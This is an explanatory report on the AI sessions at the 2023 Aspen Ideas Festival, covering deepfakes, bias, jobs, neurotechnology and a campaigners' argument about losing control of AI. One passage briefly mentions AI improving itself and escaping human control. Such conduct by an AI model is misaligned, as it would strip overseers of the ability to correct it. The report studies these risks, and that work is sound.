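# Generative AI at the 2023 Aspen Ideas Festival: who spoke, what they warned of and what they proposed

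## What was the festival's AI programme, and who took part?

The Aspen Ideas Festival is a week of talks, panels and workshops held each summer in Aspen, Colorado. The Aspen Institute, a US non-profit founded in 1949, organises the festival and runs seminars and leadership programmes in several countries. The festival began in 2005, according to the Aspen Institute's *2023 Aspen Ideas Festival* (2023), and draws politicians, executives, scholars, journalists and artists. The 2023 edition ran from 24 to 30 June. One of its seven themes was artificial intelligence, officially called "The Edge of Intelligence". The speakers on AI included a former chief executive of Google, executives from Amazon, IBM and Google DeepMind, academics, a former White House science official and at least one campaigner who was deeply worried about tools such as ChatGPT.

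Aspen Ideas, the Institute's team behind the festival and its website, planned for some 300 speakers, 150 sessions and 3,000 attendees. By 20 June the number of speakers had passed 320, according to the Aspen Institute's *Aspen Ideas Festival Releases 2023 Agenda* (2023). NBCUniversal News Group, the Comcast division that contains NBC News, MSNBC and CNBC, was the exclusive media partner. The partnership was in its second year and covered making the programme as well as reporting on it, according to the Aspen Institute's *Aspen Ideas Festival Announces Initial 2023 Speaker Lineup* (2023). NBC's people moderated sessions, one of their executives sat on an AI panel, and their live blog is now the fullest written account of several of the discussions.

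The festival's timing explains much of its AI programme. It opened not quite seven months after OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Menconi's *Ideas Fest speakers focus on blinding advance of AI in society*, a report for the local Aspen Times, gives the time ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users as two months, compared with nine months for TikTok, two and a half years for Instagram and four and a half for Facebook. Congress had begun to respond. On 16 May 2023, 39 days before the opening session, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and IBM's Christina Montgomery, who later spoke at Aspen. Two open letters on AI risk, in March and May, had brought the subject into the general press.

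### The terms, and how a chatbot picks its words

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or other output after learning patterns from many examples. A large language model is a generative system that learns to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT and Google's rival, Bard, ran on such models. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or voice recording, made by generative software, of something that never happened.

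People who worried about AI in 2023 were often worried about different things. Near-term harms are those that AI was already causing, or could cause with the technology of the day, such as bias, fake media and lost jobs. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. Arguments about existential risk often involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The boundary between these worries is blurry, as the festival's own language shows. The organisers' description of the main AI session, Aspen Ideas' *Wicked Problem*, refers to "potentially catastrophic societal risks", but the problems it lists are bias, privacy, misinformation, and effects on politics and warfare, and do not include extinction.

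Deb Roy, who directs the Center for Constructive Communication at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), briefly explained to the audience how the models work. Roy said that they make predictions, but that prediction was not the whole explanation. They also seemed to be building up knowledge of language and of the world in ways that puzzled even their developers. This account comes from NBC News Clone's *Aspen Ideas Festival* (2023), a reworded copy of NBC's live blog, so its quotations may be inaccurate. In it, Roy describes models that predict "the next question", presumably an error for "the next word".

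A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would follow the text so far. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A chatbot produces its answer by repeating these steps for each token.

Temperature, which Roy also explained, is a setting in the conversion formula. NBC's blog glossed it as a certain amount of randomness that makes the system more creative. More exactly, it is a number, T, that divides every score before the scores become probabilities:

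probability of word i = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(sⱼ / T) over all candidate words j)

Suppose the text so far is "The festival takes place in the" and only three words could come next: "mountains" with a score of 2, "summer" with 1 and "rain" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "mountains" gets a probability of 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or about 67%. At a temperature of 2, the scores shrink to 1, 0.5 and 0, so their exponentials are closer together and "mountains" has a smaller lead.

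| Candidate | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountains | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| summer | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| rain | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

(Some columns add up to 101 because of rounding.) The order of the candidates is the same at every temperature. A higher temperature only gives the unlikely words a better chance. Roy made this point on stage and connected it with the more creative and meandering output that people get when they turn the setting up. The output meanders because the software makes a new choice at every step. If the scores were the same at five steps in a row, the software would pick the most likely word all five times in about 13% of runs at a temperature of 1, and in about 3% of runs at a temperature of 2. After one unusual word, the model scores the next candidates against a different text, so small departures add up.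 A higher temperature doesn't give the model any new knowledge, because the scores come from training and temperature only affects how closely the software follows them.

### What the organisers wanted to ask

Before the festival, the organisers published an article explaining how they had built each track, what they had been reading and which questions they were still puzzling over. In the section on "The Edge of Intelligence", they compared AI to social media, expecting it to be everywhere and to have both good and bad consequences. The track would consider how to "proceed with caution".

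The reading list has 15 items. Nearly all are journalism or commentary for a general audience, and none is a research paper. Several are about what ChatGPT is, including a *New Yorker* piece on what kind of mind it has, a *WIRED* comparison with Bing Chat and Bard, and a BBC *Science Focus* article on its strengths and pitfalls. Others cover uses of AI, such as detecting breast cancers that doctors miss or talking to animals, and there are pieces on white-collar work, geopolitics and cybersecurity. A *Quartz* article describes a Google model with a skill that nobody had expected. Researchers would call this an emergent capability, meaning one that appears as a model grows, without anyone having designed or predicted it.

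Three of the 15 are also linked to speakers or sessions at the festival. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, wrote the *Foreign Affairs* essay on technology and geopolitical power. Alondra Nelson, a senior White House science official until February 2023, was the guest on the listed episode of *The Ezra Klein Show*. "The A.I. Dilemma" was a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology design, and a session at Aspen had the same title. The organisers seem to have read around the subject and then invited some of the people they had been reading, so the programme leaned towards people who already had a large public platform.

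Four of the track's five questions concerned the consequences of putting AI into industry after industry without government regulation, the effect on jobs, the possibilities in medicine, education and animal communication, and the most hopeful advances to come. The other was: "Some are speculating that AI could be a humanity-ending technology. Could it?" So extinction was on the agenda from the planning stage, though the organisers attributed the idea to others. The track also offered a hands-on workshop on saving time by having ChatGPT do your work.

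AI also came up in other tracks. The question about jobs appeared again in the economy track, which had two articles on AI in its own reading list, and the track on the mind included a question about brain-computer interfaces. AI was also the topic on Monday 26 June in "Wicked Problem", a new morning series that brought all attendees together before they split up for the day's sessions. The other announced topics in the series were educational content, affirmative action, guns, immigration and China.

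### The founder's voice

The week's first AI demonstration came before any of the panels, when Dan Porterfield, the Institute's president, opened the festival on 24 June. The opening included a short film about the Institute's beginnings, with a narrator who sounded like Walter Paepcke, the Chicago businessman who founded the Institute and died in 1960.

Porterfield (2023), in *Welcome Remarks*, explained how the festival's executive producer, Graham Veysey, had recreated Paepcke's voice. Veysey found archive footage in the University of Chicago's library and an original recording of Paepcke speaking, wrote a script, and used an AI program to render it in Paepcke's voice. Porterfield stressed that Veysey was not much of a technologist. Anyone in the audience could have used the same program to make John F. Kennedy, for example, say words he never spoke.

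Porterfield liked the film and admired the affection behind it. But, speaking as a former humanities professor, he said that "it also makes me uncomfortable", because Paepcke had not said these things. He noted in the film's defence that the full version reveals the technique and raises the ethical question. This answers a worry about deception but doesn't really answer one about appropriation, since a dead man still seems to be giving an audience a mission in somebody else's words. Porterfield evidently still felt uneasy despite the disclosure. He asked the audience to treat the film as an invitation to discuss the uses and abuses of AI, and said there would be 11 panels on the subject. One would cover representation and appropriation, starting from a fake photograph of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket that had fooled many people that spring.

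### The sessions and what survives of them

Porterfield did not list the 11 panels. Seven sessions squarely about AI have named speakers and some surviving trace.

| Session | Date (June 2023) | Speakers and their posts at the time | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wicked Problem: A.I. and the Future of Everything" (the Monday plenary) | 26 | Eric Schmidt, co-founder of Schmidt Futures and former chief executive of Google; Daniel Huttenlocher, dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing; moderator Walter Isaacson, history professor at Tulane University | Video, 42 minutes; podcast, about 45 minutes; live blog |
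| "Generative A.I. and the Rest of Us" | 26 | Bratin Saha, vice president of machine learning and AI services, Amazon Web Services; Deb Roy, professor of media arts and sciences, MIT; moderator Deirdre Bosa, CNBC | Live blog |
| Panel on ethical uses of AI | Day unknown | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, Google DeepMind; Alondra Nelson, social science professor, Institute for Advanced Study; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer, IBM; moderator Deirdre Bosa | Podcast, about 56 minutes |
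| "The A.I. Dilemma" | Probably 27 | Aza Raskin, co-founder, Center for Humane Technology; Tristan Harris, co-founder (on the bill, attendance uncertain) | Recording, 69 minutes; local press report |
| "Pope in Puffer Jacket: Deepfakes & the Media's Role in Policing A.I." | 27 | Chris Berend, executive vice president of digital, NBCUniversal News Group; Joanna Stern, technology columnist, *Wall Street Journal*; Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief, *The Verge* (on the bill, attendance doubtful); moderator Jenn White, host of the radio programme *1A* | Live blog |
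| "A.I.'s Rendezvous with Art" | Day unknown | Alexander Reben, artist | Video, 45 minutes |
| Conversation on AI for people with disabilities (title unknown) | Day unknown | Tom Oxley, clinical instructor of neurosurgery, Mount Sinai Hospital; Andreas Forsland, founder and chief executive, Cognixion | Local press report |

The Monday plenary is by far the best documented session. NBC News published the video, *Tech leaders discuss A.I. ethics and regulation at Aspen Ideas Festival* (2023), the same day, and the festival's podcast followed on 5 July as Aspen Ideas' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Everything*. The ethics panel was released on 22 February 2024 as Aspen Ideas' *Forging a Path to Ethical A.I*; the show notes identify the recording as from the 2023 festival but do not give the day. The date for "The A.I. Dilemma" comes from the Center for Humane Technology's *In the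 Press*, which lists a 69-minute item from Aspen under 27 June, but that could be the day of publication rather than of the talk. Reben's talk is on the Institute's YouTube channel, according to Class Central's *A.I.'s Rendezvous with Art*.

Two other sessions covered related topics. On 30 June the Stanford professors Rob Reich and Mehran Sahami spoke with Joanna Stern. The festival's page for the session, Aspen Ideas' *Where Big Tech Went Wrong and How We Can Reboot*, describes their subject as an obsession with optimisation and efficiency at the expense of human values. Dave Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, talked with the journalist Katie Couric about robot taxis, personal robots and computers like the one in *Star Trek*. Aspen Ideas' *Technology* lists that conversation as "Presented by Amazon".

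Saha and Roy's session was standing room only, as NBC News Clone reported, and the deepfake panel at the Wheeler Opera House sold out. When Bosa asked Saha and Roy's audience who used an AI chatbot in their everyday lives, about a third raised their hands.

### Who was on stage, and who was not

The speakers from large technology companies were Ibrahim, Saha, Montgomery and Limp, though Limp was only marginally connected to the topic. All four worked for a sponsor or a sponsor's subsidiary. Amazon was a "presenting underwriter" of the festival, IBM and Google were "supporting underwriters", and Google's parent company owns DeepMind. This is not evidence that any company paid for a place on a panel, since companies with serious AI businesses are an obvious source of AI speakers. Sponsorship alone also doesn't explain the selection, because Meta was a sponsor but does not appear among the known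 AI speakers, and Forsland spoke although Cognixion, the company Forsland founded, was not on the list of sponsors.

The two researchers, Huttenlocher and Roy, were both from MIT. Nobody in the table took part as a specialist in making advanced AI safe. Huttenlocher had closer ties to the tech industry than his title of dean suggests. He had sat on Amazon's board since 2016 and had written a book on AI with Schmidt, the other guest at the plenary.

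The speakers with government experience had all left office. Nelson had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2022, when the office drew up a set of principles for automated systems. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created and that finished its work in 2021. He is hard to place in a single group because he was also a former technology executive and an investor in the field.

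Harris and Raskin were the campaigners, and Aspen Ideas' *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) presents their mission as closing the gap between what the public hears about AI and what people close to the risks inside the laboratories were telling the two men. This arrangement was slightly odd, because they were relaying the fears of laboratory staff who could in principle have spoken for themselves.

The announcements of 1 May, 19 May and 20 June name nobody from OpenAI, the company whose product had prompted much of the discussion, and nobody from Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff had founded with safety as its stated purpose. They do name plenty of serving politicians and officials, all of them with other subjects where the agenda gives one. Education Secretary Miguel Cardona spoke on schools, John Podesta of the White House on clean energy, and Representatives Jason Crow and Tony Gonzales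 on working across party lines. These announcements are selections from a programme of about 150 sessions, so a minor appearance could have escaped them. But no serving legislator or official had a prominent AI slot. (Arati Prabhakar, the White House science director, did discuss AI in Aspen that summer, on 19 July at the separate Aspen Security Forum.)

The bill and the reports also differ on two of the speakers. The festival's page lists Harris and Raskin together, and the Institute had announced Harris as early as 1 May, but Menconi describes and pictures only Raskin presenting. The Center for Humane Technology's listing names no speaker. Harris may have been on stage without being mentioned, since a short newspaper piece leaves out a lot. Patel, the other speaker in doubt, most likely did not take part. Both the agenda and the Wheeler Opera House's *Aspen Ideas Festival* (2023) list Patel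 on the deepfake panel, but that evening's live blog, in NBC News Clone's *Aspen Ideas Festival* (2023), introduces only Berend and Stern, with White as moderator, and its photo captions show the same three people.

James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of research, technology and society, may have discussed AI at the festival in June, but this isn't confirmed. The Aspen Institute (2023) listed him among those attending, and Thomas Friedman of the *New York Times* was due to speak in the closing session. Aspen Ideas to Go released a 52-minute conversation between the two, *How Do We Put Guardrails on A.I.?* (2023), on 9 November 2023, but neither the podcast's description nor the festival's page for the episode gives a place or date of recording. If the conversation did take place at the festival, Manyika, as vice chair of President Biden's National AI Advisory Committee, would have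 been the closest to a serving official among those who spoke about AI there.

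## What benefits and near-term harms did the speakers describe?

Most of the harms that speakers described in detail were already visible in June 2023. The deepfake panel on 27 June opened with an example, a fake video of Hillary Clinton endorsing Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, for president. The fake was only half-decent, according to NBC News Clone, but Chris Berend of NBCUniversal was more worried about where people see such videos, often in places that make it easy to react without looking closely. This one was still on Twitter. Reuters had already counted it among thousands of deepfakes on social media, in a story The Star published as *Elections colliding with AI boom* (2023).

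Joanna Stern said that anyone could log in and copy a person's voice for a few dollars. Her example was a fake video of herself professing to love the middle seat at the back of a plane. That spring, she had tested how well a clone could pass for her, using Synthesia for the video and ElevenLabs for the voice. The clone fooled her family and her bank's voice check, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023). It failed in a video meeting, as she discussed on The Wall Street Journal's *Your AI Clone Can Fool Family, Your Bank* (2023). Its short sentences were convincing, but longer ones revealed that it was fake. She was most bothered by the safeguard, a box that users ticked to promise they wouldn't commit fraud, according to IAPP's *AI voice and video tool creates convincing replicas*.

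That safeguard had hardly improved two years later. Researchers tested six voice-cloning products and found that four made it easy to clone a voice from public audio and had no technical check that the speaker had agreed, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

In a subtler example from the panel, Samsung phones had been adding detail to photographs of the moon. A Reddit user had shown this in March 2023 by blurring a picture of the moon, displaying it on a computer screen and photographing the screen with a Galaxy phone. The phone's photo had craters that the blurred picture lacked. Nobody was trying to mislead anyone about the moon, but the case makes it hard to draw a line between photographs and synthetic images.

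Berend said that news organisations were investing in verification teams and would need their own AI to spot AI-made media. Stern thought detection was far behind creation, especially for audio. When fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag more real clips than fake ones. Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 clips, 100 of them fake, and its software catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real clips. It will flag 90 fakes and 495 real clips, so a journalist has to check each flagged clip by other means. Experts who met at the University of Virginia in September 2024 were still stressing the limits of detection, according to the Digital Technology and Democracy Lab's *Insights from the Visual Generative AI and Propaganda Convening* (2025).

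Berend wanted generally accepted standards for synthetic media and expected some mix of regulation and computing power to determine them. One existing candidate was Content Credentials, a scheme from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It attaches a signed record to a file, showing how the file was made and edited. This avoids the detector's problem because it lets honest publishers prove where their material came from. But a missing record proves little, since most genuine files don't have one and a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

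Neither panellist wanted journalists to avoid AI. Berend compared it to Google, a tool that reporters can hardly do without, but warned that it could also bring shortcuts and biases into the newsroom. Stern expected AI to take over repetitive tasks. By March 2026 newsrooms were using it that way, according to speakers at an event run by OpenAI, which sells the tools. Stern also said that AI could already roughly replicate her own work, which had made her think about what people still did better. She named reporting and voice, meaning a writer's way of telling a story.

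### Schmidt's forecast for 2024

Eric Schmidt predicted at the Monday plenary that "every side, every grassroots group and every politician will use generative AI" to harm their opponents in 2024, as quoted in Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023). He added that the social media companies were not ready.

Earlier that month, the DeSantis campaign had already released a video with apparently fake pictures of Donald Trump hugging and kissing Anthony Fauci, the former top infectious disease official (Reuters, *With apparently fake photos, DeSantis raises AI ante*). Platforms were also cutting back on policing misinformation. The day after Schmidt spoke, Suzanne Nossel, a member of Facebook's Oversight Board, told another Aspen audience that the company had laid off many employees and seemed to feel less outside pressure about moderation. Ron Klain, President Biden's former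 chief of staff, accepted that fakes would be part of politics and advised campaigns to recruit trusted local people to speak for them.

The counts from 2024 are much lower than Schmidt's words suggest. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan used a *WIRED* database to examine AI use in that year's elections around the world, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), counted 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, and found no sign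 that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

All these figures include only fakes that somebody noticed, and a phone call is easier to miss than a viral video. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, had worked for one of Biden's Democratic rivals, but said he had acted alone and wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI.

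Warnings like Schmidt's may also have helped to keep the numbers down. Aspen Ideas (2024) credits Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, with a successful effort to protect the island's January 2024 election, which makes it harder to say that the forecasters were simply wrong to worry. But the claim about "every side" and "every politician" was a prediction of what campaigns would do, and in 2024 most campaigns evidently found they could mislead people well enough without deepfakes.

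Schmidt's forecast looks better for 2025. That October the National Republican Senatorial Committee, an official party body, released a deepfake of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer appearing to say aloud words he had really given to a reporter. The same month a fake news bulletin in Ireland showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the presidential race, which she won easily a few days later. According to Word on Fire's *AI Deepfakes and the Theft of Moral Authority* (2025), the Vatican condemned a 36-minute video in May 2025 in which Pope Leo XIV seemed to praise Ibrahim Traoré, the leader of Burkina Faso. Campaigns and propagandists did take up the technology, though later and less universally than Schmidt expected, and Connolly's victory shows that a fake can spread without deciding an election.

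### Bias and trust

Daniel Huttenlocher, Schmidt's co-author and fellow guest at the plenary, was more interested in what AI reveals about people. Aspen Ideas quotes him as saying that "Biased A.I. learned its bias from biased people". Without excusing racist chatbots, he argued that they amplify and expose existing racism, so fixing the software alone won't deal with it.

The first half of this is plainly right about language models, which learn from text that people wrote, but bias can also come from a developer's choices. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues gave a well-known example in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American hospitals were using software to pick patients for extra care, and it predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally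 ill, the software ranked them as healthier than they were. The lower spending was itself a social injustice, as Huttenlocher could reply, but the engineers could have done a lot of good without waiting for society to change. When the researchers trained a version to predict chronic illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from about 14% to 27%.

Huttenlocher argued that people of his generation grew up thinking of print as authoritative, and still do. He called AI a "huge amplifier" of the reasons not to trust print, and said that people shouldn't trust images, video or audio either. This is sensible advice about any single clip but a bad general policy, because someone who disbelieves everything can dismiss a true recording as easily as a false one. That has become a practical problem. The human rights group WITNESS runs a rapid response force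 that helps journalists verify disputed media, and its cases include real footage that looks fake, according to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025). Smith and Worthington, in *Deepfakes with Hany Farid*, suggest that this spreading doubt may be a greater threat than the fakes.

Gavin Wilde of the Carnegie Endowment notes in *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025) that fakery is centuries old and that earlier changes in audiovisual technology also caused worry. On this view, a lot depends on whether people still have institutions they trust to check things for them. Berend seemed to have a similar idea when he said that NBC should emphasise the people behind its journalism. Huttenlocher doubted that the platforms could do this checking. At Harvard in October 2023, he said that either the left or the right would feel disadvantaged and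 go after them (Martinez, 2023).

### Jobs and market power

About a third of the audience at "Generative A.I. and the Rest of Us" already used chatbots in everyday life. Bratin Saha of Amazon argued there that AI need not mean fewer jobs. He said AI in Amazon's warehouses had let the company serve more customers, and that the company had then needed more people, NBC News Clone reported. Deb Roy agreed that powerful technologies had changed people's work before, but said the speed was new.

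Saha's argument works only if demand grows faster than productivity. If automation cuts the labour in each parcel by 30%, a company has to ship about 43% more parcels to keep the same number of workers. *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs With Robots* (Karen Weise, *New York Times*, 2025) reports that Amazon's US workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, to almost 1.2 million. But according to internal documents Weise obtained, executives had told Amazon's board that robots could let the company sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to its US workforce, which would mean more than 600,000 people it didn't have to hire. That would halve the labour per product, offsetting all of the growth in sales. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. Strictly speaking, nobody would lose a job under this plan, which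 is consistent with Saha's claim about job losses but not with the part about needing more people.

Amazon did, however, cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and about 16,000 more in January 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted in June 2025 that generative AI would shrink the corporate workforce, but he attributed the October cuts to culture rather than AI.

The 2025 evidence on AI's effect on US jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used payroll records covering millions of workers. It found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations held steady or gained. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel and colleagues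 at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings, covered the whole labour market and found no discernible disruption. Both findings can be true, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Employers might also naturally stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone. Both studies predate the much stronger models of 2026, so they can't settle the argument now.

Other speakers at Aspen shared Saha's general outlook. The financier Steven Rattner described AI's effect on work as creative destruction, in which some jobs disappear and others appear, according to NBC News Clone's *Aspen Ideas Festival live updates* (2023). The same entry gives Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI could affect 300 million jobs and raise world output by 7% "annually" over ten years. The word "annually" must be a mistake, because Goldman meant 7% in total, and growth of 7% a year would nearly double the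 world economy in a decade. Goldman also meant that the 300 million jobs were exposed to automation, not that they would vanish.

Buttle (2023), who attended the festival, advised small businesses in *Five Takeaways From The 2023 Aspen Ideas Festival* to "Be Skeptical, but Excited About AI", because the discussions gave reason for optimism that it would enhance workers instead of replacing them. Schmidt made a similar argument at Harvard that autumn, saying that too few people were being born and that automation was the only way to keep the economy growing. When he compared AI to the arrival of the computer in a graduation speech at the University of Arizona in May 2026, the crowd booed several times, according to NBC News Clone's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt booed during graduation speech about AI*.

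Roy also worried that the cost of training models would entrench the largest technology companies. Saha answered, correctly, that plenty of startups had their own models. But three months later Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in one of them, Anthropic, which made Amazon its main cloud provider. A startup can have its own model and still depend on a much larger company for the money and computers to train it. Open models make companies that only want to use AI less dependent on the largest ones, but LLaMA, the one Axios mentioned in its report from Aspen, came from Meta.

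### Brain-computer interfaces and human creativity

Speakers described the most concrete benefits in a session about the brain, evidently the one in Aspen Ideas' *Mind-Blowing Neurotech* (2023). A brain-computer interface records signals from the nervous system, and software learns which patterns go with which intentions, so that a person who can't move or speak can operate a computer. Tom Oxley's company, Synchron, makes an implanted sensor that resembles a stent and sits in a blood vessel in the brain. Andreas Forsland's company makes a headset that combines a brain interface with an augmented reality display.

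Oxley talked about dignity, Menconi reported. He said people take a working body for granted, and those who lose its functions can also lose their privacy. Forsland was excited about paralysed patients using a computer without their hands or voice. He showed demonstrations with patients at several stages of ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. According to Forsland's company, Cognixion, patients controlled a headset with their necks in the early stage, with their eyes later, and through attention alone in the last stage.

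Both men had products to promote, but independent research supports the basic promise. Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, implanted 256 electrodes in the brain of a man with ALS whose speech had become very hard to understand. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), they reported that their system decoded his attempted speech with 97.5% accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The software first estimates which speech sounds he is trying to make, and language models then work out the likely words. A synthetic voice modeled on his own from before his illness reads them out. Much the same technique fooled Stern's bank, but here its use is legitimate. The Davis implant requires brain surgery, though, and a headset may not match its accuracy.

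Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University who has written a book on these devices, was also on the neurotechnology panel. Aspen Ideas' description of her own talk, *Tracking and Hacking the Brain*, says the devices could do a great deal of good but may threaten "our last bastion of freedom" without safeguards, because AI can increasingly decode what people are thinking. The risk is probably greater for users of consumer gadgets than for Oxley's patients, who have a pressing reason to want a machine to read their intentions.

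Walter Isaacson and the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin took up less tangible questions in a conversation that the festival released that September as Aspen Ideas to Go's *Thinking, Innovating and A.I. with Walter Isaacson* (2023). According to its description, they discussed whether a society full of AI could still foster the qualities that influential people share, whether AI would augment human intelligence or degrade it, and whether empathy and compassion might remain beyond machines. These questions fit together less neatly than they seem to, because Isaacson's biographies of Steve Jobs and Elon Musk show that neither man owed his success to great empathy.

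## How was the danger of losing control of AI argued?

Aza Raskin argued in "The A.I. Dilemma" at Aspen that AI was cause for alarm, but there is little written record of what he said. Menconi reports that Raskin spoke about emergent capabilities in models like ChatGPT, gave an example from drug discovery, and asked people to think about limits on AI as well as its abilities.

Raskin and Tristan Harris had been giving a talk of the same name since the spring, and it is much better documented. The Singju Post has a transcript of the version given in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, at what the Center for Humane Technology describes as a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers. Raskin also gave the talk at DWeb Camp in California, which ended on 25 June, probably two days before the Aspen session. *AI Dilemma* (Raskin, 2023), the camp's description of the talk, has a sentence about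 people inside the laboratories that is almost the same as one in Aspen's description. So the March talk is probably a good guide to the argument at Aspen, though the examples may have changed, because OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, five days after the March talk.

The argument starts with the transformer, a design for AI models that can treat almost anything as a language, including pictures, sound, DNA and brain scans. Before it arrived in 2017, Raskin said, researchers in speech, vision and robotics used different methods and made small, separate gains. Afterwards, an advance in one field became an advance in all of them, and as the models grew, they developed abilities that nobody had planned. Harris and Raskin called them "Golem-class" AIs, after the clay figure in Jewish folklore that comes to life, but said they were not claiming that the models had minds or goals of their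 own.

The two men said that a technology that confers power starts a race, in this case to release these models, and that the race ends in tragedy unless the competitors coordinate. In an NBC interview that spring, transcribed in *Video Link*, Harris said the launch of ChatGPT was "like firing the starting gun", because other companies thought they would lose to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, if they held back.

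Society, meanwhile, adapts slowly. Harris and Raskin cited social media as a precedent. Its engineers had only wanted to maximise engagement, but by the time the damage was clear, elections, journalism and teenagers' friendships all depended on the platforms, so regulating them was very hard. Harris and Raskin wanted to act on generative AI before the same thing happened.

Harris and Raskin were mainly worried that society would lose control of the technology, which can happen even if AI has no goals of its own and every machine does exactly what its owner wants. They also described the scenario in which AI improves itself and escapes human control, and called it a real concern, but said it was not their subject. Their argument depends less on emergence than Raskin's emphasis suggests, because companies could race and legislators could fall behind even if developers predicted every new ability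 perfectly.

The March talk did use extinction to get the audience's attention. Harris said half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they couldn't control AI, and compared this to boarding a plane whose engineers gave the same odds of a crash. The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, but only about 160 people answered that question, which also covered permanent disempowerment short of extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) later surveyed 2,778 researchers and found broadly similar results. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The plane comparison is weaker, because engineers can calculate the risk of a crash from long experience and nobody has such a record for advanced AI.

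### The 40,000 molecules

At Aspen, Raskin gave the example of a drug-discovery model that generated 40,000 toxic molecules, including chemical weapons, in six hours after what Menconi calls a "minor tweak". *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Fabio Urbina and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which used a specialised molecule generator that normally avoided toxic compounds. For a conference on the security risks of new science, the researchers changed the model's goal so that it searched for them.

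This is a poor example of emergence because the system, which was not a chatbot, did what its operators had just told it to do. It produced only designs. Software predicted their toxicity, and nobody made any of them. Turning a design into a weapon would take chemists, materials and equipment.

It is a much better example of misuse. Urbina's team had worked on such software for years and admitted that they had hardly thought about how somebody could abuse it, so the ease of the change surprised them. (Raskin may have used the example this way himself. A short newspaper report can easily merge two separate points.)

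### Did the models' abilities really appear suddenly?

In March, Raskin's evidence for emergence included tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes. He said language models had reached roughly the level of a nine-year-old before researchers noticed. Tomer Ullman of Harvard had already challenged that interpretation in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). When Ullman made small changes to the test stories, such as making a closed container transparent, the model often gave the wrong answer. The scores had improved without anyone planning it, but it wasn't clear that they measured theory of mind.

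The usual source for the general claim is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues. They use "emergent" more strictly, for abilities that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic with numbers of a few digits until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then they improved sharply.

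Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model has the same chance, p, of getting each one right. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's chance of success is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
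|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

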